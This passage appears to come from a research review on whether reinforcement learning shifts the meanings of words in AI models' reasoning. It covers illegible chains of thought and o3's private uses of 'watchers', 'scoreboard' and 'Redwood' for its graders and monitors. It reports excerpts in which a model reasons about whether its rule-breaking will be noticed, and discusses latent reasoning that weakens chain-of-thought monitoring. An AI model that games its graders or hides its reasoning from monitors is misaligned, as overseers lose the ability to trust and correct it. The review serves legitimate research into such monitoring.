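The results on private conventions are mixed. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) reports that language models that also take images succeeded in reference games without forming pacts with particular partners. But *GlossoGen* (2026) lists several recent studies in which models did form conventions, including work by Vaduguru and colleagues, whose models developed conventions that people can understand. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers used only a prompt to get models to produce task-specific variants of language, and assessed how hard these were for outsiders to follow. A capable model may therefore be able to depart from ordinary usage without further training, if prompted to.

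Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* that agents would do better without human language, because words fit badly with the long lists of numbers that models compute with, and putting a thought into words loses information. If they are right, other codes would serve a learner better than English, as the argument for drift requires. Developers mostly prefer English anyway. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls emergent codes in language-model systems "typically undesirable", but it also describes training agents to write whatever natural-language messages maximise success at a task. Similar training made the wording of the 2017 negotiators and the 2020 speakers drift.

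In the earlier studies, the drift came from changes to the weights, so experiments with frozen models can't show what such training would do. The closest evidence from language models is probably Sullivan and Koller's finding that separately trained copies of a model became harder for one another to follow, though those copies weren't communicating with each other.

### Limits or power

The early experiments are often taken to show that a learner produces human-like symbols because of its limits rather than its power. This seems mostly right for the structure of a code. Kottur's agents developed a compositional code only when their limits ruled out any other kind, and Chaabouni's networks gave common inputs short messages only when long messages were penalised. People have similar limits, since speaking takes effort and nobody can memorise a separate word for every object. The rule is not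 that simple, though, because the sender in the sketch experiment used very few symbols and still used them inconsistently.

These experiments varied the vocabulary, the memory and the penalty on messages, but they didn't compare weak learners with strong ones under the same conditions. The caption experiment comes a little closer, since the gap between the listener and people grew as training was allowed to change more of the networks, but the networks stayed the same size. The claim that more powerful learners drift further is still largely an extrapolation.

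Limits may also have the opposite effect on a model that already knows English. Penalizing length made the code of Chaabouni's networks more like a human one because the networks had started without a language. A language model penalized for every token has an incentive to abbreviate, and its abbreviations could move away from ordinary usage. Vaduguru's models are a hopeful case, since people could still understand them even though they had to be brief.

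The effect of larger populations is also unclear. Mordatch and Abbeel's agents all ran the same network, so separate learners didn't have to agree with each other, and most of the other experiments used pairs. Suppose ordinary English succeeds 80% of the time with anyone, while a pact succeeds 96% of the time with one partner and 70% with everyone else. If the speaker has to use the same messages for all its partners and meets them equally often, the pact averages 83% with two partners but only 78.7% with three. More partners would then favour English, but only if the other partners don't learn the pact. If they all train together, the whole population could adopt it. *Xeno-Interpretability* cites experiments in which networks that communicated came to represent the world more alike, and suggests that training agents together could therefore produce concepts that people don't share. Having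 at least one partner that keeps to human usage may matter more than the number of partners.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A better test would start with pretrained language models of several sizes from the same family. One model might inspect damaged goods and report to another, which decides whether to repair, return or scrap them. Researchers would reward both models for good decisions and update their weights. They would then vary one factor at a time, such as model size, the penalty for sending messages, memory of earlier messages or the number of partners, and compare the models at equal levels of success.

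Two measures would be needed. In Lazaridou's, a person replaces the listener and researchers measure how far success falls. The second could add human judges to a procedure from *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026), which shows several agents the same events and checks whether they apply a term to the same ones. If two models agreed with each other about "damaged" in 98 cases out of 100, but with people in only 80, the word would probably have acquired a private meaning. If the models also agreed with each other in only 80, they might simply be making mistakes. This second measure would miss "Mike has a hat", because the sentence was true, but replacing the listener with a person would reveal the private convention.

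If a model's power drives symbols away from convention, the gap between the trained listener and people should widen as models get larger, even when the penalty for sending messages and the memory stay the same. If those two limits matter more, the gap should depend mainly on them. It might also shrink in larger models, since they know English better and reward training tends to stay close to what a model already does. A shrinking gap would be good evidence against the concern, at least for agents that begin with human language.

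## Whether reasoning models keep the ordinary meanings of words

A reasoning model starts from human language, as the negotiators and caption writers did, but it can be rewarded even if nobody else can follow its chain of thought. Companies and researchers have published some very strange chains of thought, though much of the strangeness probably has causes other than words losing their meanings.

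A text can have an odd style and still mean what it appears to mean. Sullivan and Koller give an example in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which is a laboured way to say that only owners can merge. A text can also use shorthand, which leaves out what a reader can usually put back, or contain filler that adds nothing to the answer. Or it can use an ordinary word in a new sense. Readers notice odd style, shorthand and filler at once, but they may miss a new sense because it can occur in a normal sentence. Of these, only a new sense bears directly on whether the model still follows the human convention.

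### How illegible the reasoning is

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) compared 14 models. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then gave coherent final answers. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. Among models trained in the same way, larger ones tended to be less legible, and legibility fell on harder questions.

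The result about size is some of the most direct evidence for the concern that more powerful learners drift further. But it measures legibility, which is an imperfect guide to whether words keep their ordinary meanings. A note that switches between English and Chinese would presumably score badly, although a bilingual reader might follow it easily. A fluent sentence that used "red" to mean "this case is finished" would score well despite the changed meaning.

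To test whether the illegible text contributed anything, Jose cut the reasoning off at a threshold of legibility and had the model continue from there. Accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that something in the missing text helped, but it could have been readable steps among the gibberish. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a report on training experiments with small models, adds that a chain of thought with pieces missing is unfamiliar to the model, which could lower accuracy whatever the pieces contained. In some cases, paraphrasing the illegible passages reportedly restored the model's performance. If so, those passages had content that ordinary language can express.

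Some researchers doubt that these models are as illegible as the scores imply. People who have used R1 extensively describe its reasoning as usually readable, and one who went through hundreds of chains of thought from openly available models couldn't get unintelligible results without contriving them. It is also a little puzzling that the average scores for R1-Zero (4.59) and R1 (4.30) are so close, where a higher score means less legible text, because DeepSeek trained R1 partly to stop R1-Zero's mixing of languages. Either that training achieved little, or the scores mostly measure something it didn't change.

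### Watchers, scoreboards and Redwood

Some of the strangest published reasoning comes from OpenAI's models. One excerpt from o3, about whether anyone will notice that it has broken a rule against using code, includes the words "they can inspect vantage of conversation". Another is about what "the final reward of this conversation (makes illusions) may test". Sullivan and Koller reproduce some of GPT-5's reasoning from an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It includes the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions". It's hard to say what "illusions" means in either model's reasoning, or whether it means anything.

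In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), OpenAI describes less conspicuous changes that matter more here. During a part of o3's training in which reinforcement learning improved its capabilities, before any safety training, the model increasingly reasoned about how someone might be grading or monitoring it, beyond what the story in its prompt mentioned. OpenAI calls this "metagaming", after players who use knowledge from outside a game to choose a move within it.

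Early in this period, the model rarely used "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator". It later used them more often, and increasingly to refer to something outside the story that oversaw or scored the model. The researchers found these new uses only through extensive manual reading, whereas they had found words like "illusions" and "overshadows" by comparing word frequencies in the chain of thought with those in ordinary web text.

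This is probably the best published evidence that reinforcement learning has changed the sense of words in a leading model, but it isn't proof. A word can come to refer to different things without changing its meaning, as "my boss" does when someone changes jobs. "Watchers" ordinarily means whoever is watching, so o3 may have used it more often for monitors just because it was thinking about monitors more often. This explanation fits "scoreboard" and "aggregator" less well. A scoreboard displays a score that somebody else has decided, and an aggregator collects things, so using either for whatever judges the model's work stretches the word. But people often stretch words this way, and a reader who saw the whole passage might well guess what was meant.

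The clearest case is "Redwood", the name of an AI safety research group. On the five tests that OpenAI examined, o3 used this name more often than "OpenAI", and seemed to apply it to nearly anything connected with AI safety or evaluation. METR had noticed that GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was being evaluated but attributed the evaluation to the wrong organisation, such as Redwood. If GPT-5 uses the name as o3 does, it may have meant something like "safety people", much as British speakers say "hoover" for any vacuum cleaner, and may not have been mistaken about who was testing it. Anyone who took the name literally would be misled, so this use of "Redwood" isn't approximately conventional.

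### Whether the shorthand is human

Critics of the idea that models are inventing a language say that most of what looks like one is how people write in a hurry. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2's sentences get shorter when it works through a long puzzle about the order of events named after animals. It drops verbs such as "is", leaves out spaces after commas and abbreviates the animals' names. DeepSeek penalised long reasoning during training, so this shortening could be the beginning of a more efficient code.

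That explanation has a problem, because a model's output length is measured in tokens and the abbreviations don't reduce the token count. The word "dog" is one token while "Dg" is two, and "fish" is one while "Fs" is two. One passage in this shorthand took 92 tokens, and the same passage with the words written out took 89. If training had shaped the shorthand to be brief, it should use fewer tokens than ordinary words. A model imitating human notes would abbreviate wherever people do, whether or not that reduced the token count.

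The occasional Chinese in DeepSeek-V3.2's reasoning supports the same conclusion. In one example, the model writes the last character of a phrase meaning "also don't know" as a different character with the same pronunciation. People who type Chinese phonetically on an English keyboard make this mistake easily. Since the model doesn't type, it most likely learned the mistake from text written by people who type this way.

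Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, found something similar when they traced where models get the word "wait", which many write before reconsidering a step. In 18 reinforcement learning runs that began with a model that hardly ever used the word, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" remained below 0.05 occurrences per 1,000 tokens in 17 of the runs. By contrast, 13 of 14 such models adopted the word after fine-tuning on other models' written reasoning. In OLMo-3, a model whose developers have released every stage of training, the word appeared in a late phase of pretraining that included reasoning texts.

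Reinforcement learning seldom introduces a new word, but it can greatly change how often a model uses one it already has. In one version of OLMo-3, the rate rose from about 5 to about 13 per 1,000 tokens, and something similar happened with o3's use of "watchers". The rarity of new words doesn't show that new senses are rare, because a new sense can attach to a word the model already has.

Defenders of the drift explanation reject the complaint that researchers have picked out the oddest examples, because o3 uses its unusual words very often. "Overshadow" occurred up to 60,000 times as often as in web text, and it was more frequent when o3 answered science questions than in the misbehaviour tests that most of the published excerpts come from. This answers the complaint about selection, but we can't infer a word's function from its high frequency.

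They also reply that developers may have trained the legible models to reason legibly. Participants in the dispute say that Anthropic trained directly on the reasoning of its earlier Claude models, and that later ones first learned from those models' reasoning. For many other models, nobody outside the developer knows how the reasoning was trained. Ordinary English in a model's reasoning is therefore weak evidence that words keep their meanings under reinforcement learning that doesn't target legibility.

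The critics reasonably object that this makes the drift explanation very hard to test, since any legible model can be attributed to some unknown intervention. Training on the reasoning text also doesn't reliably make it more readable. Researchers who have studied o3's reasoning say that its long repetitions of words like "disclaim" appeared mostly after safety training, which used example reasoning as a target. The new senses of "watchers" and "scoreboard" had developed before that, so the repetitions and the new senses probably have different causes. Other companies' models don't repeat themselves like this, but that is weak evidence that their words have kept their ordinary meanings.

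### Why reasoning might become strange

A model might find a code that works better than English, or its usage might drift at random because nothing keeps it in place. There are other possibilities that have little to do with meaning. In reinforcement learning, a success makes everything in the attempt more likely, including a stumble that happened to follow a good idea, so a model can acquire pointless habits as a tennis player acquires lucky socks. Filler might help a model that is going round in circles, by putting some distance between it and the text it keeps repeating. Or two learned routines might interfere with each other. (A model might also learn to hide its reasoning from people, which is a separate problem.)

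These explanations predict different results if someone removes the strange text.

| Proposed cause | Effect of removing the strange text | Would a substitute work as well? |
|---|---|---|
| A better code | Accuracy falls | Not plain English of the same length |
| Random drift in meaning | Accuracy falls | Plain English |
| Accidental habits | Little change | None needed |
| A break from repetition | Accuracy falls | Other filler |
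| Interfering routines | Little change, or an improvement | None needed |

More than one could be true of the same model. For example, an accidental habit could later become useful if the model came to rely on text it was already producing.

*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects* reports attempts to produce strange reasoning on purpose. The researchers took two small models already trained on R1's reasoning and trained them further on mathematics problems. Their most effective method was to raise the *sampling temperature*, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. At a temperature T, the program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. For example, if there are only two possible tokens and one has a probability of 0.001, a temperature of 1.5 increases that probability to about 0.01.

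Models trained on school mathematics at a temperature of 1.5, with a small extra reward for varied output, produced more and more nonsense while their accuracy stayed the same or improved. Asked how many weeks of babysitting would pay for a telephone, one model correctly subtracted 240 from 800 and divided by 80, but scattered fragments of computer code and characters from several alphabets through its sentences. Little or none of this happened at 1.3 or without the extra reward. With a larger set of problems, a model trained at 1.5 eventually wrote some nonsense even when the researchers returned the temperature to normal. It began one sentence with "FFFFFF need to find" instead of "I need to find".

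In nearly every example, the steps needed for the answer were still there in plain English. The researchers conclude that the models had learned to ignore the nonsense, which fits accidental habits much better than a new code. They judged this mainly by reading the texts, and they suggest the stricter test of training one model on the original texts and another on the same texts without the nonsense.

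They also rewarded a model for moving away from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. It solved the problem in normal English and then added hundreds of repeated punctuation marks, which was an easy way to earn the extra reward without changing the meaning of any word.

Limits on length didn't produce a useful shorthand either. When the researchers trained a model to use about 50 tokens per problem, it mostly stopped calculating and produced text to fit the target length. Asked by how many metres one runner beat another, it wrote three times that the answer was 14 (it is 56). One reader of the report, who had trained a small model to forecast events with a penalty for straying from a target length, found that longer targets disrupted its reasoning. The reasoning was normal with a target of 600 tokens, strange at 1,000 and complete gibberish at about 1,600, presumably because the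 model had nothing left to add.

These experiments show that strange text can be mostly filler. They are weak evidence about o3 because the models were small, the training was short, and a temperature of 1.5 is unrealistic. Random symbols are also much easier to ignore than an ordinary word with a slightly new sense.

### Whether the ordinary meaning does the work

Even if every word in a chain of thought looks normal, the words' ordinary meanings may not be what helps the model. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) let four openly available models finish reasoning about mathematics problems, altered the reasoning text, and then made the models answer immediately.

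Replacing the whole text with filler lowered accuracy by 0.52 to 0.60 on one set of problems, on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest model's accuracy fell by 0.82 and 0.69 on two sets of competition problems. Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 0.045. Shuffling the individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as removing the text, although the right answer still appeared in 33% to 45% of the shuffled texts.

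This is only weak evidence that the models depend on the sentences' ordinary meanings. Shuffling sentences is harmless largely because one of them usually states the answer. When the researchers kept only the first quarter, half or three-quarters of the largest model's text on one set of competition problems, it got 13%, 33% and 60% of the problems right. The answer had already appeared in 16%, 38% and 68% of the shortened texts. These tests therefore mostly measure how well a model can find an answer in a finished text, and much less how it used words to reach that answer.

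He and colleagues also prove that a model can't solve some problems without the content of its chain of thought, however it was trained. A transformer can do only a limited number of sequential steps before it produces a token. If a problem needs more, the model has to write intermediate results and read them back. One of their tasks was to combine a list of rotations, with 60 possible results. Small networks that wrote down the result so far after each rotation were right every time on lists of up to 128. When filler replaced these results, the networks were right about one time in 60, no better than guessing.

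Accuracy clearly depended on the notes, but not on the particular names used in them. As in the signalling games, many other codes would have worked equally well, such as one that consistently swapped the names of the 60 results and changed them back at the end. Replacing the text with filler would ruin all of these codes equally, so a fall in accuracy shows that the text has useful content, but not that the content is what a reader would take it to be. He and colleagues say that none of their results requires the text to be readable.

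Other experiments suggest that a model may not need the ordinary meanings of the words in its reasoning. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory replaced a model's correct reasoning texts with incorrect or irrelevant ones without hurting its performance on a formal reasoning task. Researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought. In a third study, between 30% and 60% of the reasoning steps in several leading open models had very little effect on the models' answers.

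The result with dots is compatible with the theorem. He and colleagues explain that extra tokens with fixed content let a transformer do more calculations in parallel, but not more in sequence. Dots can therefore replace reasoning on some tasks but not others. The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed also accept that findings from smaller open models may not hold for the leading ones.

Kambhampati thinks the text in a chain of thought works rather like mumbling to oneself to jog the memory, where related words may help but it hardly matters which. If this is right, a word could keep its usual relations to other words without the model using its ordinary meaning or giving it a private one. This seems more plausible for a stray "aha" than for a running total, since a model that writes the wrong total will usually carry the mistake forward.

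### Reasoning without words

Some models reason partly in lists of numbers instead of text. COCONUT, a method from Meta, feeds the model's final activations from one step back in as the input to the next, without choosing a token in between. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it outputs a token. Researchers call this *latent reasoning*. It is the extreme case of drift from ordinary meanings, because these lists of numbers had no ordinary meaning to begin with.

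Redwood Research, the group whose name o3 borrowed, explains in a 2026 proposal how reasoning in text differs from reasoning in lists of numbers. A model's tokens at least begin with their human meanings. Choosing a token is also an abrupt step, and training can't work backwards through it to adjust the token slightly, so a new use has to appear in one of the model's own attempts first. With lists of numbers, training can work backwards through the chain of steps and shift each number a little in whatever direction helps later steps. For the general argument for drift, this removes most of the difficulty of getting from one code to another.

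A list of numbers can also hold far more information than a token. A choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits, while a list of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits, though a model would be unlikely to use them all.

The proposal includes a way to measure how much of this hidden reasoning a system can do. It counts the longest sequence of elementary calculations that doesn't pass through text. For an ordinary transformer this is roughly

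layers × (4·⌈log₂ h⌉ + ⌈log₂ s⌉ + 17),

where h is the length of the list of numbers at each position, s is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 60 layers, h = 4,096 and s = 131,072, the depth is 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. It stays at 4,920 however long the model reasons, because every token is a fresh passage through text. If the same model took 1,000 latent steps instead, its depth would be 4.92 million. Redwood Research finds no open model that reasons in text with a depth above 17,000.

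Work by He and colleagues shows that a fixed number of latent steps has the same kind of limit as a single pass, which a model can get past only if the number of steps grows with the problem. But a model that could take enough latent steps would no longer need to write down its intermediate results. Redwood Research notes that the chain of thought of Astra, OpenAI's latest model, is much less useful for monitoring than those of its predecessors. The cause is unclear, and the group says only that the public evidence is consistent with a design that does more of its reasoning without writing it down.

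A model with a very low depth could still use words unconventionally, for example by calling its grader a scoreboard. Redwood Research counts a token as text even if later training has made the text illegible, because the aim is to identify changes in design.

### What would show a change of meaning

Kou and colleagues' work on "wait" includes two methods that researchers could apply to other words. In one, a program groups all occurrences of the word by how they are used in context, then compares each group's share before and after training. The comparison uses *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, a relative of KL divergence. For example, if 10% of a model's uses of "scoreboard" refer to a hidden grader before training and 60% do afterwards, the divergence is about 0.21 bits. To find out how much of a divergence could be due to chance, the researchers split the occurrences from before training in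 half and compare the halves with each other.

This alone would not show whether a word's meaning had changed or only the topic. A model that reasoned about graders more often after training could produce the same 0.21 bits without using any word in a new sense. The comparison would need to use the same situations before and after training, some with a literal scoreboard, some with a hidden grader, and some with both. If meanings had changed, the model would choose a different word for the same thing.

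The other method tests when a model uses a word. For each problem, Kou and colleagues wrote the opening steps of a correct solution and made a copy with one arithmetic error. They had the model continue both, and recorded how often it wrote "wait" or a similar expression soon afterwards. From the two rates they calculated how well the model's use of these expressions distinguishes errors from correct steps, and how readily it uses them overall. One course of reinforcement learning made OLMo-3 better at distinguishing errors from correct steps, but also more likely to write such expressions when there was no error.

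These two changes can have opposite effects on a reader. Suppose one step in ten contains an error, and before training a model writes "wait" after 60% of errors and 10% of correct steps. Then 40% of its "waits" follow an error. If training raises the rates to 90% and 30%, the model distinguishes errors slightly better by Kou and colleagues' measure, but only 25% of its "waits" now follow one. A reader who takes "wait" as a sign of an error will therefore be misled more often.

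Neither method shows how the word functions in the model's own reasoning. Researchers could test this by replacing the word with different candidate meanings. If "scoreboard" has come to mean "grader", substituting "grader" should leave the rest of the reasoning and the answer mostly unchanged, while substituting "display of the score" should disrupt them. People who hadn't seen the training data could also read the original passages and say what they took the word to refer to. Using another language model as the reader would be risky, since Kou and colleagues found that automated judges of how often models revise their reasoning could show the opposite trend from human readers.

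Outsiders can do all this only with open models, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw reasoning. OpenAI would have to run the tests on "scoreboard" and "Redwood" itself.

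## Whether ordinary meaning can be kept or recovered, and at what cost

If OpenAI found through testing that "scoreboard" had acquired a new sense, it could train its next model differently, or leave the current one alone and learn to translate what it writes. Researchers have tried versions of both, though mostly on similar problems rather than this one.

### A reward for staying in one language

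DeepSeek put almost no constraint on how its model R1-Zero reasoned. According to the company's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the reward depended only on whether the answer was right and whether the model marked off its reasoning in the required format. The developers skipped supervised fine-tuning because they thought human patterns of reasoning might stop the model from finding better ones. During training, the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought.

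For R1, the developers first fine-tuned the model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. During reinforcement learning they then added another reward:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the chain of thought.

If the target language is English, a 200-word chain of thought with 30 words in Chinese gets a reward of 0.85. DeepSeek added this to the reward for the answer.

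The developers trained a seven-billion-parameter model with and without the language reward to see how the reward affected performance. The model mixed languages more and more during training without the reward, but the mixing stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores were about the same with the reward, and coding scores were slightly lower. This is one small model, but the loss in performance doesn't look large.

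The language reward has the most influence on questions where the attempts all succeed or all fail, and the least where some succeed and others don't. This is because DeepSeek's method collects 16 attempts at each question, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If all 16 answers are right, but eight chains are entirely in English and eight are 98% English, the rewards of 2 and 1.98 become +1 and −1. The tiny difference in language then has as much effect as a difference between right and wrong answers normally would. If instead the eight mixed chains lead to right answers and the eight English ones to wrong answers, the rewards of 1.98 and 1 also become +1 and −1, and training favours the mixed chains.

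Sullivan and Koller cite the lower scores as consistent with their theorem that a cap on drift caps reward. But they also say it is unclear whether mixing languages is really drift, since bilingual people do it too. This seems to undermine their use of the scores, because a model that uses the Chinese word for "red" in an English sentence has kept the word's ordinary meaning. DeepSeek measured the drop in scores from keeping a model to one language, which may be quite different from the drop from keeping words to their ordinary senses.

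*Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) later measured this in more detail. It tested which languages models used in their reasoning and answers, using mathematics problems in eight languages and at four levels of difficulty. Gemma-3-12B mostly answered in the expected language. Phi-4-mini did so for problems in English and Chinese but not in several other languages.

These measures check only which language a word belongs to, so a chain of thought that used "red" or "scoreboard" in a private sense could still earn the full language reward.

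### Staying near a reference model

The most common general remedy is to penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Training maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence is an average over the trained model's outputs, so it rises when the model writes things the reference would hardly ever write.

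We can calculate where this leads in a simple case, where the model only chooses between plain English and a private shorthand, and each has a fixed success rate. Training ends with each style's share proportional to

(its share in the reference model) × exp(its success rate ÷ β).

If the reference model uses the shorthand 1% of the time, the trained model uses it this often:

| Advantage of shorthand in success rate | β = 0.001 | β = 0.1 |
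|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| 1 percentage point | 99.6% | 1.1% |
| 40 percentage points | nearly 100% | 36% |

A penalty of any strength pulls back usage that drifts at random, but if the new usage earns more reward, the result depends heavily on the penalty's strength, β.

DeepSeek set β to 0.001 for R1-Zero, though the table is only a rough guide to that run because of how DeepSeek rescaled its rewards. It also replaced the reference with the current model every 400 steps, which divides the 10,400 steps of training into 26 periods. Even with β at 0.1, a shorthand with an advantage of one percentage point would grow from 1% to 12% over 26 periods, if each period lasted long enough to reach its end point. A penalty with a moving reference slows drift but doesn't limit how far the model can eventually drift.

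This penalty still allowed R1-Zero's vocabulary to change a lot. The word "wait" was nearly absent early in training and became common after step 8,000, unlike in most of the runs that Kou and colleagues examined. Words such as "check", "mistake" and "however" became five to seven times as frequent overall. These changes in frequency don't show that any word changed its meaning.

A fixed reference model and a larger β would keep the model closer to the reference. But the penalty applies to new ways of solving a problem as well as to strange uses of words, since the reference model would have been unlikely to write either. It may even be larger for a new solution, which changes many words, than for a new sense of one word in an otherwise ordinary sentence.

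### Examples, pictures and pupils

Developers can also alternate reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, as in the training of the 2017 negotiators, which returned to human dialogues. DeepSeek did this with R1. After the first round of reinforcement learning, it used *rejection sampling*, in which a model writes many solutions and the developers keep those that pass certain checks. It then fine-tuned on the solutions it kept, along with other kinds of text, before a second round of reinforcement learning.

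The examples therefore came partly from a model that reinforcement learning had already changed. If that model had used "scoreboard" for a grader in some of its correct solutions, and the checks didn't catch this, fine-tuning would have taught the new sense again. Human dialogues don't carry this risk, but people have written few examples of long reasoning on very hard problems.

In the second round, a reward model did evaluate R1's reasoning, as part of scoring the whole response for safety. Another reward model scored helpfulness from the final summary alone. Training on a safety score somewhat discourages alarming words, but it does little to encourage the use of "tested" in its ordinary sense.

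Two older remedies address meaning more directly. In 2019, Lee, Cho and Kiela studied a pair of agents that translated French into English and then English into German, and rewarded them for the German translation. The English drifted. Requiring it to be probable under an ordinary language model helped with grammar, and requiring it to fit a picture helped with meaning. Using both requirements worked best. The picture requirement would penalise a speaker that called the ground a "tree", but a picture can't show whether a program has been tested or whether a model is sure.

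In 2020, Yuchen Lu and colleagues proposed *seeded iterated learning*. They copied an agent that already knew some human language, trained the copy on the task, and then had the original imitate the copy's messages, so the original never learned directly from the reward. They repeated this cycle many times. The idea comes from research on human languages, which every generation of children has to learn afresh, so features that are hard to learn tend to disappear. The method reduced drift in a small signalling game and a translation game, and the agents also did better at their tasks.

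Both experiments used networks far smaller than today's models. The second remedy also protects only against uses that are hard to learn, and a pupil could probably learn o3's broad use of "Redwood" easily.

### Why readable text isn't enough

Sullivan and Koller show a small Llama model's chain of thought on a problem about the price of grooming a dog. After reinforcement learning, the reasoning mixes up the cost of the grooming with the cost of the dog, which the problem never mentions. The sentences are readable, but someone who saw only the reasoning might well conclude that the problem was about buying a dog.

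Many users want models to write more clearly. Some tell them to use only Simplified Technical English, a restricted form of English for technical manuals, and others run the output through a "Claudish-to-English" translator. These methods may make the text much more pleasant to read, but they don't check what the words refer to. If a model wrote "tested" to mean "looks as if it would work", a translator that took the word in its ordinary sense would make the sentence clearer but leave it misleading.

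For a stronger test of the remedies, researchers could deliberately train a model to use "tested" in a private sense in software reports, and confirm that the reports misled programmers. They would then apply each remedy at several strengths, and record how often the reports still misled programmers and how much reward the model lost. They would also apply the remedies to models that started with the ordinary meaning, while training them on a task that rewarded the private sense slightly more, because a remedy that can't undo a change might still prevent it.

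If some remedy kept programmers from being misled with almost no loss of reward, developers could keep ordinary meaning, at least for the words in the test. If every remedy that worked greatly reduced reward, they would have to choose between capable models and ones people can understand. We can't tell from the theorem which to expect.

### Whether different learners form the same concepts

If training can't keep the ordinary meanings, people might still be able to learn the new ones. A model that had only swapped "red" and "blue" would be easy to translate once somebody noticed. A word for a concept that people don't have would be much harder to translate, so how well translation works depends on whether different learners tend to form the same concepts.

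*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews the evidence that they do. The boldest version of the claim, the *Platonic representation hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola, 2024), is that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality.

The formal argument for it starts from how often events occur together. The *pointwise mutual information* of two events a and b is

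PMI(a, b) = ln( P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ).

If 1% of scenes contain a fire engine, 2% contain a siren and 0.8% contain both, then the two occur together 40 times as often as they would by chance, and their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is ln 40 ≈ 3.7. Huh and colleagues assume that each event leaves exactly one distinct trace in every medium, such as photographs or text, so the PMI is the same in each medium. Some training methods give every item a vector, or list of numbers, such that the dot product of two vectors approximates the PMI of the two items. An image network and a text network trained this way should therefore end up with the same arrangement of vectors, apart from a rotation.

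"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" predicts that the representations of larger models will converge more. This is because fewer representations suit a model that has to do many tasks, a larger network is more likely to find one of them, and networks seem to be biased towards simple solutions.

John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis*, a few years older, makes a similar prediction for a different reason. Most details of a physical system don't affect anything far away. The exact positions of the molecules in a tyre hardly matter to the driver, but the pressure does. Wentworth therefore expects a wide variety of learners to find the same summaries, such as pressure, and he thinks human concepts are largely summaries of this kind.

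Ramidi and Scharp defend a more modest claim, that vectors from different languages and media have a common structure. They take no position on whether the structure is growing or accurate, and they reject the idea that it reveals the fundamental nature of reality. Dragons don't exist, but "dragon" is close to "serpent" and "monster" in text, and pictures of dragons are close to pictures of serpents and monsters. They think the structure comes from patterns in human experience, because people made the texts and the pictures.

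### Translating without a dictionary

Researchers measure the resemblance between two networks mainly in two ways. In *representational similarity analysis*, they calculate how similar each pair of items is within each network and then compare the results. One network might give cat and dog a similarity of 0.8, dog and truck 0.2, and cat and truck 0.1. Another might give the same pairs 0.5, 0.3 and 0.25. The figures differ, but their order is the same, so the usual rank correlation is 1. In the other method, researchers look for a simple transformation, such as a rotation, that maps one network's vectors onto the other's, and check whether it matches each item to the same item in the other network.

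The most relevant results come from researchers who had no matched pairs. Schnaus and colleagues took a vision model and a language model and tried to match ten kinds of picture with ten names, using only the similarities within each model. There are 3,628,800 possible matchings, the same as the number of perfect codes with ten signals. When they searched all of them, they matched up to 100% correctly. A version of the method that could handle more items then classified another set of pictures, also of ten kinds, and got 51.1% right, compared with 10% for guessing.

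An outsider who has both models can sometimes work out the convention from the pattern of similarities. This partly answers the argument that only convention connects a signal with what it stands for.

Jha and colleagues come closest to translating between models. Their method, *vec2vec*, converts one text model's vectors into another's without matched pairs, the original text or access to the first model. The converted vectors had a cosine similarity of up to about 0.92 with the correct ones, where 1 means the same direction. The converted vectors also kept enough information to reconstruct part of the original text.

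Even at a cosine similarity of 0.92, about 15% of a vector's squared length lies in other directions (1 − 0.92² ≈ 0.15). That part could be harmless noise, or it could include the difference between "tested" and "looks as if it would work", which a translation can easily lose even when it gets the topic right.

Other results are weaker. In one comparison between word vectors and recordings of brain activity from people listening to stories, the better of two language models had an average correlation of about 0.09.

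### What the resemblance might come from

Some of the resemblance may come from how researchers train networks. Many training methods pull matching examples together and spread everything else out evenly, which could give separate networks similar arrangements whatever the data were about. Ramidi and Scharp cite a prediction that small changes to the training procedure would weaken or destroy the resemblance.

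The measures can also mislead. Similarity analysis sometimes gives a close match between arrangements with quite different overall shapes. *Centered kernel alignment*, another popular measure, can give a distorted score because of a few outliers, too few examples, or vectors that all point in roughly the same direction.

A third criticism is that people made all the data. Photographs record the light that human eyes can see, usually from about the height of a human head, and audio recordings cover the sounds that human ears can hear. Networks trained on such data might agree because one species collected all of it on one planet.

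This last criticism weakens the Platonic hypothesis much more than it weakens the hope of translating a model's words into ours. If a model's concepts come from human data, they are more likely to have human counterparts, whatever reality is like. But the same explanation gives no reason to expect human counterparts for concepts that a model develops later, when it learns from its own attempts at a task. Most of this evidence concerns networks that learned from fixed collections of text, pictures or sound. If the finding that separate runs of a model became harder for one another to follow after reinforcement learning holds up, it suggests that we can't assume convergence under that kind of training.

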